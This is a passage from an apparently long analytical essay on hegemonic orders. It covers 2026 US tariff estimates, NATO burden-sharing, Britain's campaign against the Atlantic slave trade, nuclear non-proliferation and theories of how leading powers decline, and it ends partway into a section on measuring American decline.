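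The Budget Lab put the average tariff rate in late November 2026 at 11.4 per cent (Hindustan Times, *Why This Is a Terrible Time for New Tariffs*), and the Tax Foundation, an American research group, put it at 12 per cent (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*). Krugman put it at about 7 per cent, noting that importers had found workarounds and that the administration had exempted some companies and industries. On these estimates, the average was between three and five times its level before April 2025.

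Part of the difference may come from how each estimate weights imports. Fitch Ratings' *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls to 7.4% on Latest Tariffs* (2026) calculated the July rate at 8.4 per cent using the goods Americans bought in 2024, but 7.4 per cent using their purchases in early 2026, because they had switched towards goods with lower tariffs. Imports from China had fallen by 43 per cent, while imports of electronics and semiconductors, most of them exempt, had risen from 340 billion dollars to an annual rate of about 800 billion. An average based on current purchases can understate how closed a market is, because it leaves out goods that a tariff has kept out.

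On 25 November 2026 the administration proposed further tariffs on China, the European Union, Taiwan and 11 other countries, saying they produced too many factory goods. The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* gives the proposed rates as 20 per cent for China and 15 per cent for the European Union, Japan and South Korea. If an import already faced one of the July duties, only the higher rate would apply. The Budget Lab expected the average tariff rate to reach 13.9 per cent, close to its level before the court ruling. A hearing on the proposals was due on 25 January 2027.

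The theory's coercive version helps explain how other governments reacted. China answered the American tariffs of April 2025 with steep tariffs of its own before the two countries agreed a truce, but many other governments made deals. ActionForex's *Changing the Game* counted 19 countries that had done so by February 2026. The court ruling removed the legal basis for the tariff rates in those deals. *Changing the Game* still expected governments to delay carrying out their promises rather than withdraw openly, for fear of new tariffs or of losing American cooperation on defence and technology. The temporary surcharge had to be the same for every country, so the United States could not use it to reward one partner or punish another. The duties it introduced in July could vary by country, which restored some of that leverage.

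Some governments resisted. Brazil, whose trade talks with the United States had stalled, condemned the November proposals and threatened to retaliate, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026). The dispute with Canada also worsened. McClelland and Wong (2026) report in *TPC Tariff Tracker* that Trump banned certain Canadian imports in September.

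For the theory, it matters more whether other countries also close their markets to one another, as they did in the 1930s. Their decisions in early 2026 were mixed. In January, the European Union signed a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after more than two decades of negotiations. The same month, Mexico raised tariffs to as much as 50 per cent on many goods from countries with which it had no trade agreement, including China. Mexico sells most of its exports to the United States and was under American pressure over Chinese goods, so its tariffs may be an example of a dominant market spreading protection instead of openness. The European agreement suggests that other large economies can still open their markets to each other while the United States closes its own.

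The new tariffs have not yet coincided with a world slump, which is when Kindleberger thought an open market mattered most. The American economy was growing quickly in late 2026, and total spending, not adjusted for inflation, was 6 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Foreign producers could still sell a great deal there despite the tariffs. In a recession they would have fewer American customers as well as higher duties, and other governments would face more pressure to keep out the goods that the United States no longer bought.

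## What does it take to protect other states and enforce a rule worldwide?

A government can keep its own market open by changing its own laws, but to defend an ally or stop a forbidden trade, it has to act where other governments claim final authority. The United States has promised to defend European countries since 1949, and Britain spent sixty years trying to stop ships of every nation from carrying slaves across the Atlantic. American efforts to keep nuclear weapons from spreading combine both tasks, since many countries that could have built the weapons wanted protection in return for not building them. In all three cases, the work grew well beyond the original plan.

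### Why the largest ally pays more

The members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) promise to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. In the early 1960s, its smaller members mostly spent a lower share of their income on defence than the United States did, although the European ones were much closer to the Soviet army. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that self-interest was enough to explain this difference, which some people attributed to American moral superiority.

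Suppose an army division costs 9. To a large country the first division is worth 24, the second 20, the third 16, the fourth 12 and the fifth 8. An ally half its size values each one half as much. Alone, the large country would pay for four divisions and the small one for two. In an alliance, the large country still pays for four. A fifth would be worth only 4 to its ally, so the ally buys none. But a fifth division would be worth 12 to the two countries together, more than it costs, so the alliance ends up with too few divisions, and the large country pays for all of them.

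In practice, small allies do spend something on defence. Free protection leaves a country better off, and it may spend part of the gain on more defence. The large country, meanwhile, finds it increasingly hard to raise taxes. In an all-out war, a country may even put everything it gains from its allies' help into fighting. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew rapidly.

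Olson and Zeckhauser tested their model on the 14 NATO members for which they had 1964 figures. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest economy, spent 1.7 per cent. By the same figures, the United States had about 60 per cent of the members' combined output and paid about 71 per cent of their combined defence spending. The rank correlation between a country's national product and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

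The main exception was Portugal. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, more than any member except the United States, because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. Without Portugal, the correlation would be about 0.73. Olson and Zeckhauser's model allows for such private benefits, which give a country a reason to keep a larger army whatever its allies do. They concluded that an alliance whose members distrust each other may have larger forces, though it will coordinate them less well.

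The test counts a country's whole defence budget as a contribution to the alliance, but the American budget also paid for forces in Asia, which had little to do with protecting Europe.

As with the rescue fund, the large ally has too much at stake to make a convincing threat to withdraw, because the common enemy would gain from taking an undefended ally. Some allies also cost almost nothing extra to defend. Belgium, for example, was behind the lines that NATO already had to hold to defend West Germany and France.

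From the 1970s on, the economist Todd Sandler and others changed the model to treat defence as a mixture of goods. A nuclear threat can deter an attack on every ally, but a tank division in Norway does little for Greece. In 1967 NATO adopted a strategy that relied more on conventional forces and less on early nuclear retaliation. Each country then had more reason to pay for its own defence, and later studies found that the link between a country's size and its share of the burden weakened. Olson and Zeckhauser's result therefore seems to depend on the kind of protection the leader provides.

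### How NATO's promise grew

In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that the North Atlantic Treaty would not require the United States to send large numbers of troops to Europe. Two years later, after the Korean War had begun, the United States was sending four more divisions, and an American general commanded the allied forces. A government can easily break a written promise to fight, but with American soldiers in the path of an invasion, the United States would probably be at war from the first day.

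The American promise to defend its European allies became harder to believe once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, because defending Paris might then mean losing New York. The United States stationed nuclear weapons in several European countries and gave allies a part in planning their use. These added commitments were largely necessary to protect the allies, since a guarantee does not deter an enemy who doubts it.

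American governments also used the guarantee to obtain financial support. In the 1960s West Germany bought American weapons to offset the cost of the American troops stationed there. In 1967, while Washington was considering troop withdrawals, the West German central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for gold. West Germany was thus helping to support the Bretton Woods system in return for military protection.

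NATO kept growing after the Soviet Union collapsed, from 16 members in 1990 to 32 now. Most of the new members had been under Soviet control and wanted protection from Russia, so the expansion reflected their interests as well as American ones. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 is harder to connect with its original task of defending its members, because Yugoslavia had not attacked any of them. By then the alliance had commanders, bases and aircraft ready to use, and its governments wanted to stop the violence in Kosovo.

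### Spending and doubt in 2025 and 2026

In 2014, when only three NATO members spent 2 per cent of national output on defence, the allies agreed to aim for that level within a decade. By 2025 NATO expected every member with armed forces to reach it. At a summit in The Hague that June, the allies set a new target of 5 per cent by 2035, made up of 3.5 per cent for core defence and 1.5 per cent for related spending such as roads, bridges and cyber security. Spain said it could supply the forces expected of it for about 2.1 per cent.

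Size no longer predicts which NATO members spend the largest share of their GDP on defence. NATO estimates that in 2025 Poland spent about 4.5 per cent and the United States about 3.2 per cent, and that the small Baltic states also spent a larger share than the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed for this, since a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a larger one far away.

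President Trump had also made American protection less certain. On his way to The Hague he said that the treaty's mutual defence clause had many definitions. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European allies that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member. He dropped the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general.

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, an ally that expects less free protection buys more of its own, so doubts about American protection should raise European spending. But spending had already been rising since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and nobody can say how much of the later increase came from fear of Russia and how much from doubts about the United States. Those doubts could also embolden Russia, so Europe may have to spend more just to deter an attack as well as before.

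### Searching other countries' ships

Britain banned its own subjects from the slave trade in 1807. According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, its ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Traders of other nations soon took over the business. Between 1811 and 1850, ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic per decade.

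During the Napoleonic Wars the Royal Navy could seize slave ships under enemy flags as prizes of war, but it lost that right when peace came. Burroughs (2015), in *Suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*, describes how the seizure of a French ship, the *Louis*, led to a legal case that Britain lost. A British captain could no longer search a foreign merchant ship in peacetime unless the ship's government had agreed.

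Britain therefore had to get permission from each country separately. Under treaties signed with Portugal and Spain in 1817 and the Netherlands in 1818, each side's warships could search the other's merchant ships. A captain who found slaves took the ship to a mixed court, with one judge and one arbitrator from each country. These courts sat in ports including Havana, Rio de Janeiro and Freetown in Sierra Leone. Martinez reports in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* that they heard more than 600 cases and freed nearly 80,000 people. At their busiest, they may have dealt with one in every five or six ships in the slave trade.

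The slave-trade courts decided whether a ship's capture was lawful, not whether the people on board had a right to freedom, as a University of Kent article explains. Lobban notes in *International criminal law and the slave trade* that the slave trade was not then a crime under international law, so the courts could enforce only the treaties. Martinez calls them the first international human rights courts, which describes their results better than their legal purpose.

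Captives could die because a court lacked authority over the ship that carried them. In 1833 a British warship captured the *Maria da Gloria* with 432 captives on board. The court in Rio decided that it had no authority over a Portuguese ship, so the captors sent it back across the Atlantic to Freetown, where another court returned it to its owner. The ship then sailed for Brazil again. In all, 208 of the captives died.

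Slave traders also exploited gaps in the treaties. Some captains carried several flags and sets of papers and used whichever protected them on that part of the voyage. A naval officer who seized the wrong ship could be personally liable for damages. Traders could also wait on the coast with an empty ship until the patrol had left, so Britain sought the right to condemn ships equipped to carry slaves even if none were on board. Spain accepted this in 1835. But as long as one country refused to let Britain search its ships, traders of any nation could use its flag.

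### Force against the weak

By the early 1840s more than twenty countries had signed treaties against the slave trade, but several did little to enforce them. Britain's decision on whether to search their ships without permission depended partly on how strong those countries were.

In 1839 an Act of Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships and take them to British courts. Three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1845, after Brazil let its own treaty lapse and closed the mixed court at Rio, Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, a similar law against Brazilian ships. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and sent men inland. Kaufmann and Pape call this a short undeclared war. In September Brazil passed a law against the slave trade, and this time it enforced the law.

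Britain treated stronger countries differently. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but popular anger over them forced Britain to suspend the agreement in 1845. In 1841 British officials claimed a right to board ships flying the American flag just to check whether they were really American, but backed down when the United States objected. Britain began searches in Cuban waters in 1858 but stopped because it feared the United States might respond by seizing Cuba. The United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war.

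The patrols intercepted about 1,600 slave ships with some 160,000 people on board. They also made the trade riskier and more expensive, so they probably kept it from growing more. But in the late 1840s, when the squadron was near its largest, West Africa was still exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year. One reason was that in 1846 Britain had stopped charging higher duties on foreign sugar than on sugar from its own colonies. Sugar became cheaper for British consumers, and planters in Brazil and Cuba wanted more slaves to grow it.

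The largest fall in the slave trade came when Brazil closed its market. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarises a study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, says that the patrols were at best modestly successful and that Brazil's law had the biggest effect. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade. They count Brazil's decision as a result of British coercion, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Martinez concludes that neither force nor law would have been enough alone.

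### From the sea to Lagos

Traders kept captives in barracks on shore until the patrols had gone, so naval officers began to attack the barracks. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman destroyed several at the Gallinas River, south of Sierra Leone. A Spanish trader named Burón sued him for the loss. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, records that the court ruled for Denman in 1848, and that the navy attacked the Gallinas barracks again the next year.

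Freeing people also brought new duties. In December 1844 three men told a magistrate in Freetown that traders had enslaved them for a second time. The navy had rescued them years earlier, and they had settled in Sierra Leone before going to work outside the colony. The colony's acting governor demanded redress from the local chiefs and, unsatisfied with their answer, authorised a naval expedition. He could hardly ignore the capture of men who had been promised freedom, but protecting them meant using force in places that Britain did not govern.

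Enforcing the ban on the slave trade could end in annexation, as it did in Lagos, in what is now Nigeria. Its ruler, Kosoko, refused to give up the trade, and his exiled rival, Akitoye, asked Britain for help. In December 1851 the British navy bombarded the town, drove out Kosoko and put Akitoye in his place. Akitoye signed a treaty banning the trade, and a British consul moved in. Ten years later, Britain pressed Akitoye's son to hand over Lagos in return for a pension, while a warship lay offshore. Lagos remained under British rule until Nigeria became independent in 1960.

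Until 1851, each step Britain took responded to a real way of evading the ban. The annexation of Lagos is harder to justify on those grounds. The British government said it needed Lagos to finish off the slave trade, and ships were still taking captives from the nearby coast to Cuba. But Brazil's market had been closed for a decade, Lagos had become an important port for palm oil, and officials also listed encouraging lawful trade among their reasons. Ending the slave trade gave Britain a reason to enter Lagos, but commercial interests seem to have played a large part in its decision to stay.

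This outcome does not establish the aim of the whole campaign. Kaufmann and Pape point out that Britain's earlier West African bases were far from the main sea routes and brought little profit, and that Lagos was the first with much economic potential. Burroughs, however, cites research by the historian Robin Law suggesting that Britain's anti-slavery treaties with African rulers prepared the way for colonial expansion, because British officials gave those rulers' sovereignty less weight than that of Western states. The treaties could have had this effect even if nobody adopted them for that purpose.

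The people the navy rescued often had little say in what happened next. Officials placed many of them in apprenticeships in Sierra Leone or shipped them to the West Indies as "free emigrants". Burroughs thinks these arrangements are hard to distinguish clearly from the bonded labour they had escaped.

The West Africa squadron ended its patrols around 1870, after the Atlantic trade had died out. But the navy applied the same prohibition elsewhere. *Envoys of Abolition* (2019) lists campaigns in the Indian Ocean from the 1860s, in the Western Pacific against the kidnapping of labourers, and in the Red Sea and Persian Gulf as late as the 1930s.

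### What did the campaign cost?

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade lost it about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, and an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. They call it the most expensive international moral action in modern history. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of their national product between 1975 and 1996.

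Most of this cost came from Britain obeying the rule itself while its competitors broke it. Enforcement through ships, diplomacy and courts cost 0.05 per cent of national income a year, less than 3 per cent of the total. The two largest items were the business that Britain lost by leaving the slave trade, at 0.55 per cent, and lower exports to its West Indian colonies, at 0.54 per cent. The estimate also includes higher sugar prices and the 20 million pounds that Parliament paid slave owners when it freed the slaves in British colonies.

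Kaufmann and Pape's estimate of 5,000 lives and roughly 2 per cent of income covers the whole Atlantic effort and the freeing of Britain's own slaves, but *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* applies it to the campaign against the trade to Brazil alone. The estimate depends on how much Britain would have earned if it had kept slavery, which nobody can observe. Martinez cites a narrower comparison by the historian David Eltis, in which the direct cost of suppression from 1816 to 1862 roughly equalled Britain's profits from the slave trade between 1761 and 1807.

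Estimates of the naval effort vary too. Burroughs estimates that the squadron had more than 36 ships and 4,000 men at its peak, and made up about 15 per cent of the warships in service. Martinez estimates that all anti-slavery patrols together took between a sixth and a quarter of the navy's ships. By either estimate, Britain used a considerable part of its fleet for a task that brought it no obvious gain.

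Some critics doubt that the public knowingly accepted such a sacrifice. Although the lost trade was invisible to most people, the payment to slave owners was visible, and the government expected it to require a 4 per cent rise in all taxes for ten years. British consumers also paid more than 5 million pounds a year extra for sugar between 1835 and 1846 because of duties on foreign sugar. Parliament then removed that protection, which shows that consumers' willingness to pay was limited.

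Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence in suppressing the slave trade mainly to domestic politics. Protestants outside the Church of England saw slavery as one of several sins for which God might punish the nation. They made up about a fifth of voters after 1832, and elections were close enough that neither main party wanted to lose them. In 1850 Parliament defeated a motion to withdraw the naval patrols. Gwee and Tan found that moral and political beliefs explained the votes on such proposals better than economic interests did.

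The dispute with France may have done Britain greater harm. Kaufmann and Pape argue that it helped push Britain towards Russia and made the tsar overconfident before the Crimean War. Britain and France had other quarrels, so it is uncertain how much the campaign contributed. Even so, a strict account of the burdens of enforcement should include the harm to relations with allies.

### Keeping count of nuclear material

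A rule against nuclear weapons depends much more on inspection than a rule against the slave trade did, because a country can work on a nuclear weapon inside an ordinary-looking building, while a slave ship was visible from another ship's deck.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries could keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised not to acquire any. In return, they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union both pushed for the treaty, so no single hegemon ever enforced the rule alone.

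The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members keep the promise. A power station reports how much nuclear fuel it receives, uses and stores. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, put seals on containers and install cameras that record between visits. They aim to notice if enough material for a bomb goes missing, an amount they put at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

This system could check only what a country had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly next to sites they had visited. In 1997 the agency adopted a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask for access to undeclared places and take samples of dust and soil. Checking compliance required this wider access, because counting declared material does not reveal what a government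 has hidden. Well over a hundred countries have accepted the protocol.

Controls on trade grew in much the same way. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would not sell. Even manufacturers that have never handled uranium now need licences to export specialised pumps, metals and electronics, because a weapons programme could use them.

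### Protection in exchange for restraint

Inspections can reveal that a country is building a nuclear weapon, but they can't remove its reason for wanting one. For many American allies, that reason was a nuclear-armed neighbour. The United States promised to deter the neighbour for them, an arrangement known as the nuclear umbrella.

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory and joined NATO the following year. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty under American protection. Both had the industry to build a bomb, so their restraint mattered more than that of countries that could not.

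The United States used both its security guarantee and diplomatic pressure to stop South Korea from building nuclear weapons. In 1971 it withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from the country, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned him that going ahead would put the whole security relationship at risk, and pressed France to drop the sale. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and the plant deal collapsed early the next year.

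The threat worked because South Korea depended on American soldiers, loans and trade, and could not count on finishing a bomb before it lost them. A country without an American guarantee had less to lose. But the guarantee had also helped to create the problem, since Park's programme followed the withdrawal of American troops. To enforce the rule, the United States had to keep soldiers in Korea even if there were cheaper ways to defend it.

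This mixture seems to have worked fairly well, judging by the number of nuclear-armed states. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. American policy was not the only reason, since some governments didn't want an expensive weapon that might make their neighbours seek one too. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, when it saw fewer threats on its borders and was moving towards the end of apartheid.

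### Exceptions and failures

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States could threaten North Korea with sanctions or war, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The United States gave way when using force became too risky, as Britain had with France.

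American governments also made exceptions for friends. By 1969 President Richard Nixon had accepted that Israel would keep its nuclear weapons as long as it did not test or announce them. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm Afghans fighting the Soviet army. A 1985 law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device before the country could receive aid. Presidents did so until 1990, a year after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. By then the evidence about Pakistan's programme was stronger, and the United States was also freer to act on it.

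In Iraq, the United States and its allies went further than preventing proliferation required. They invaded in 2003 after claiming that the country had kept banned weapons programmes. International inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and wanted more time, and searches after the invasion found none either. The war overthrew the government and led to an occupation of more than eight years, although inspections were already serving to prevent proliferation. Some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years, and the rule against proliferation gave them a public reason to do so.

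Iran was a harder case because its nuclear work was real. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited uranium enrichment and accepted close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who had last counted about 440 kilograms of the 60 per cent material. Bombing could destroy machinery, but the inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

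Promises of protection have also failed. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet nuclear warheads in 1991, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads, and in 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders, but the agreement did not oblige anyone to fight for it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Keeping the warheads might not have prevented the war, since Ukraine might not have been able to use or maintain them, but other governments could see that the promise had given Ukraine little protection.

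As doubts about NATO grew, American allies began to consider nuclear protection that didn't depend on the United States. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron of France offered to discuss how French nuclear weapons might protect other European countries. Two days later, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at its own options related to nuclear weapons. In South Korea, polls regularly find that about seven in ten people want their country to have nuclear weapons. If the United States withdrew its guarantees to save money, it would lose its best argument against allies getting their own nuclear weapons and would have to use threats to stop them.

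## Why do hegemonic orders erode?

Defending allies, lending during financial panics and enforcing rules all cost money, and a leading state may struggle to pay for them even while its economy is growing. Many explanations of decline start from this problem. Others focus on the leader's partners, who may find alternatives to it, or its own voters, who may tire of paying.

### Expansion and its limits

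In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) treats a state's expansion roughly as an economist treats a firm's. A state extends its territory or influence as long as the next step brings in more than it costs. Suppose its first province yields 10 a year and costs 4 to hold, the second yields 8 and costs 5, and the third yields 6 and costs 6. The state gains 9 a year in total and has no reason to expand further. Gilpin calls the system stable when no powerful state expects to gain by changing it.

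He thinks this stability is temporary, because the cost of defending a position tends to rise faster than the income that pays for it. If the neighbours get better weapons and each province costs 3 more to defend, the same state only breaks even, although it has not lost a battle.

A society can spend its income on protection, consumption or investment. Suppose it spends 10 of every 100 on protection and 70 on consumption, which leaves 20 to invest. If protection rises to 14 and consumption to 74, investment falls to 12. The economy then grows more slowly, and the next choices are harder. Gilpin thinks societies usually cut investment, because people come to expect comforts that only the elite once had, and governments find it very hard to take them away. In the seventeenth-century Netherlands, taxes for fleets and armies pushed up the price of food. Workers then demanded higher wages, which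 made Dutch goods less competitive abroad.

Hegemonic orders erode partly because other countries learn the leader's methods. Germanic tribes picked up Roman military skills, and the Mongols acquired Chinese metalworking. In the modern world, trade and foreign investment spread industrial techniques, so an open economy that enriches the leader also helps its competitors. Newcomers can adopt the latest methods without paying to develop them, and they often pay lower wages. As they grow stronger, the leader has to spend more to stay ahead. Gilpin quotes an estimate by Harold and Margaret Sprout that American military spending in the 1950s and early 1960s was fifty to a hundred times Britain's in the 1860s, after adjusting for inflation. The Sprouts thought Britain's spending had bought at least as much influence.

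Gilpin admits that protection takes a smaller share of national income in modern times than it used to. He also doesn't say how long decline should take. It may take a few decades or a thousand years, which makes the tendency very hard to test. By his account, British dominance lasted about a century, while the Byzantine and Chinese empires each lasted a millennium.

### What a declining leader can do

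A leader whose commitments cost more than its income can try to raise more money. Higher taxes may provoke a revolt, and Gilpin attributes the French Revolution partly to the taxes the monarchy needed for its rivalry with Britain. Inflation hides the cost only for a while. The best solution is to produce more with the same resources, as imperial China did for centuries, but people who profit from the old methods tend to resist new ones.

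The leader can also try to cut its costs. It may attack a rival before the rival grows stronger, which is how Gilpin explains Sparta's war against Athens. It may advance to a frontier that is easier to defend, as Rome did, at the risk of having even more to defend. Or it may give up territory. The state with three provinces would be 3 a year better off without the third. But if its retreat encouraged the neighbours, and each of the two remaining provinces then cost another 2 to hold, it would be 1 a year worse off than if it had stayed.

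Britain retreated fairly successfully before 1914. In the 1890s it settled a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana on American terms, in effect accepting American primacy in the Caribbean. It allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. These agreements let it concentrate on Germany, which was building a battle fleet close to British shores. Britain gave up these commitments while it was still very powerful, so a smaller role abroad does not always mean a state has collapsed.

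### Does decline end in war?

If the leader can neither raise enough money to meet its commitments nor cut them enough, Gilpin expects the result most often to be what he calls a hegemonic war. Such a war draws in all the major states and decides which of them will set the rules. His examples include the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. The danger grows when there is little room left to expand, so that one state's gain is another's loss. It also grows when the leader fears that its position will worsen with time, since it may then fight to limit its losses. Gilpin found no case in which a dominant power willingly gave up its dominance to avoid war.

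The winner of such a war need not be the challenger. Germany fought Britain twice, but the United States, Britain's ally, took Britain's place. The end of the Cold War fits the theory less well. In 1981 Gilpin considered the Soviet-American confrontation the worst danger to international stability, though he was cautiously optimistic, partly because each side could destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Ten years later the Soviet Union broke up, and the distribution of power changed enormously without a war between the superpowers.

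If nuclear weapons have made hegemonic war too destructive to fight, a leader could decline for a long time without a settlement that decides who replaces it. Ikenberry argues in *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics* that states, technology and violence change over the centuries in ways that are not cyclical, which is a more general reason to doubt that the old pattern will repeat.

### Kennedy on overstretch

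The historian Paul Kennedy popularized a similar argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers the five centuries after 1500. He used the term "imperial overstretch" for a state with more commitments than it can afford to defend. Habsburg Spain fought in the Netherlands, Italy and the Mediterranean, and its kings repeatedly defaulted on their debts even as silver arrived from America. Kennedy thought that the United States of the 1980s could no longer defend all its interests at once. He hoped American leaders would keep the country's relative decline slow and smooth, and he did not predict a sudden fall.

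The Soviet Union, which Kennedy had also considered overstretched, collapsed first. American defence spending then fell from about 6 per cent of national output in the mid-1980s to about 3 per cent in 2000, while the economy grew strongly. In 2002 Kennedy wrote that no country had ever been so far ahead of the others. His mechanism may still be right, since the American recovery came as the military burden shrank. But the cost of leadership can also fall when a country loses a rival.

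### How the dollar weakened its own promise

The dollar's role under Bretton Woods shows how a leader can undermine itself by doing what other countries need. The United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. As trade grew, those governments wanted more dollars in reserve, and most of the supply had to come from the United States.

Suppose the United States has gold worth 20 billion dollars and foreign governments hold 10 billion dollars. The United States can easily keep its promise to exchange those dollars for gold. If trade grows and foreign governments come to hold 40 billion dollars, the gold covers only half. Governments may then rush to exchange their dollars before the gold runs out, as depositors do in a bank run. If the United States protects its gold by sending fewer dollars abroad, other countries run short of reserves, and trade suffers.

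This problem is known as the Triffin dilemma, after the Belgian-born economist Robert Triffin, who described it in *Gold and the Dollar Crisis* (1960). The American gold stock fell from about 25 billion dollars in 1949 to about 18 billion at the end of 1960. By then, foreigners held more dollars than the gold could cover. When President Nixon ended the promise to exchange dollars for gold in August 1971, only about 10 billion dollars' worth of gold was left. The allies had helped postpone that decision. According to Gilpin, they in effect lent the United States the money for its position in the world by accepting dollars, because doing so suited their own economic and security interests.

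Kindleberger disagreed with Triffin's diagnosis. In a 1966 article in *The Economist*, he, Emile Despres and Walter Salant compared the United States to a bank, because foreigners kept short-term deposits in dollars while Americans made long-term investments abroad. They argued that a shortage of gold was as normal for the United States as a shortage of cash is for a bank, and that the real danger was a loss of confidence. The dollar's later history partly supports them. Triffin was right that the US promise to exchange dollars for gold would not last, but the dollar remained the main international currency without it.

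Eichengreen argues more broadly that a hegemon's willingness to stabilise the monetary system tends to undermine its ability to keep doing so. A system that depends on one country's dominance may therefore work well for years while weakening that dominance.

A dominant power can also erode its own lead outside monetary affairs. The United States helped to rebuild Western Europe and Japan, defended them and bought their exports, and their companies became serious competitors. But the United States also gained richer customers and stronger allies, so its smaller lead was partly a result of the policy's success. Nor does providing stability necessarily exhaust the provider. A loan that stops a panic can be repaid with interest, and the dollar's problem came largely from a fixed gold price that the United States eventually abandoned.

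### Capacity, will and consent

A hegemon may stop performing a function because it no longer can, because it no longer wants to, or because other states no longer accept it in that role. These problems have different causes and remedies, though people often call all of them decline.

Oil is a clear case of lost capacity. After the Middle East war of 1967, Arab exporters tried to cut off supplies and failed, partly because the United States could pump more oil. Webb and Krasner explain that the exporters succeeded in 1973 because the United States had become an oil importer and no longer had spare production. It was still the world's largest economy by far, so a state can lose capacity in one field without losing it in general.

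At the London conference of 1933, the United States had the means to help stabilise currencies, but Roosevelt chose not to. France withdrew its consent in 1966, when President de Gaulle pulled French forces out of NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, although the United States was able and willing to keep them in France.

It can be hard to tell lost capacity from lost will. In 1971 the United States might have kept its promise to exchange dollars for gold by raising interest rates and cutting spending, including on the war in Vietnam. Those measures would have raised unemployment at home, and Nixon faced an election the following year. Whether he could have kept the promise depends on how much hardship American voters would have accepted.

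Losing other states' consent can also drain a leader's capacity, because it now has to pay or threaten states that once complied when asked, and both are expensive. For example, stationing troops in a country that wants them costs less than holding an unwilling country by force.

### Finding another supplier

An order can erode while its leader is still the strongest state. Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon argue in *Exit from Hegemony* (2020) that this has been happening to the American-led order. Rival powers, mainly China and Russia, build alternatives to its institutions. Smaller states start to use these alternatives. Political movements inside the leading countries, often linked to similar movements abroad, also turn against the order.

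In the 1990s, a government that needed a large loan had few possible lenders besides the United States, its allies and the institutions they controlled, such as the International Monetary Fund. These lenders could therefore insist on reforms. Suppose a loan is worth 100 to a country's rulers, but the required reforms reduce that value by 40. The rulers accept because they still gain 60 and have no better offer. If China then offers a loan worth 80 with conditions that take away only 10, they gain 70 by choosing that one instead. The older lenders have as much money as before, but they must now offer better terms or lose the borrower.

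In 2004 the IMF wanted Angola to be more open about its oil revenue, and Angola instead borrowed 2 billion dollars from China, with oil as security. A second supplier can also help a state get better terms from the first. In 2009 Kyrgyzstan announced that it would close an American air base, just after Russia had promised it about 2 billion dollars in aid and loans. The United States kept the base for another five years by raising the annual rent from about 17 million dollars to 60 million.

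How easily a state can leave a hegemonic order depends on what it needs. Several countries can lend money for a railway, but only the Federal Reserve can create dollars in a panic, and few states could replace the American security guarantee to Japan. An order may therefore lose development lending to competitors long before it loses its role in crisis lending or defence. New suppliers also set their own conditions. China, for example, expects its partners to accept its position on Taiwan.

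### How far did the United States decline?

The best test of the decline thesis is whether the American lead kept shrinking. Webb and Krasner compared American output with the output of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and of its largest members.

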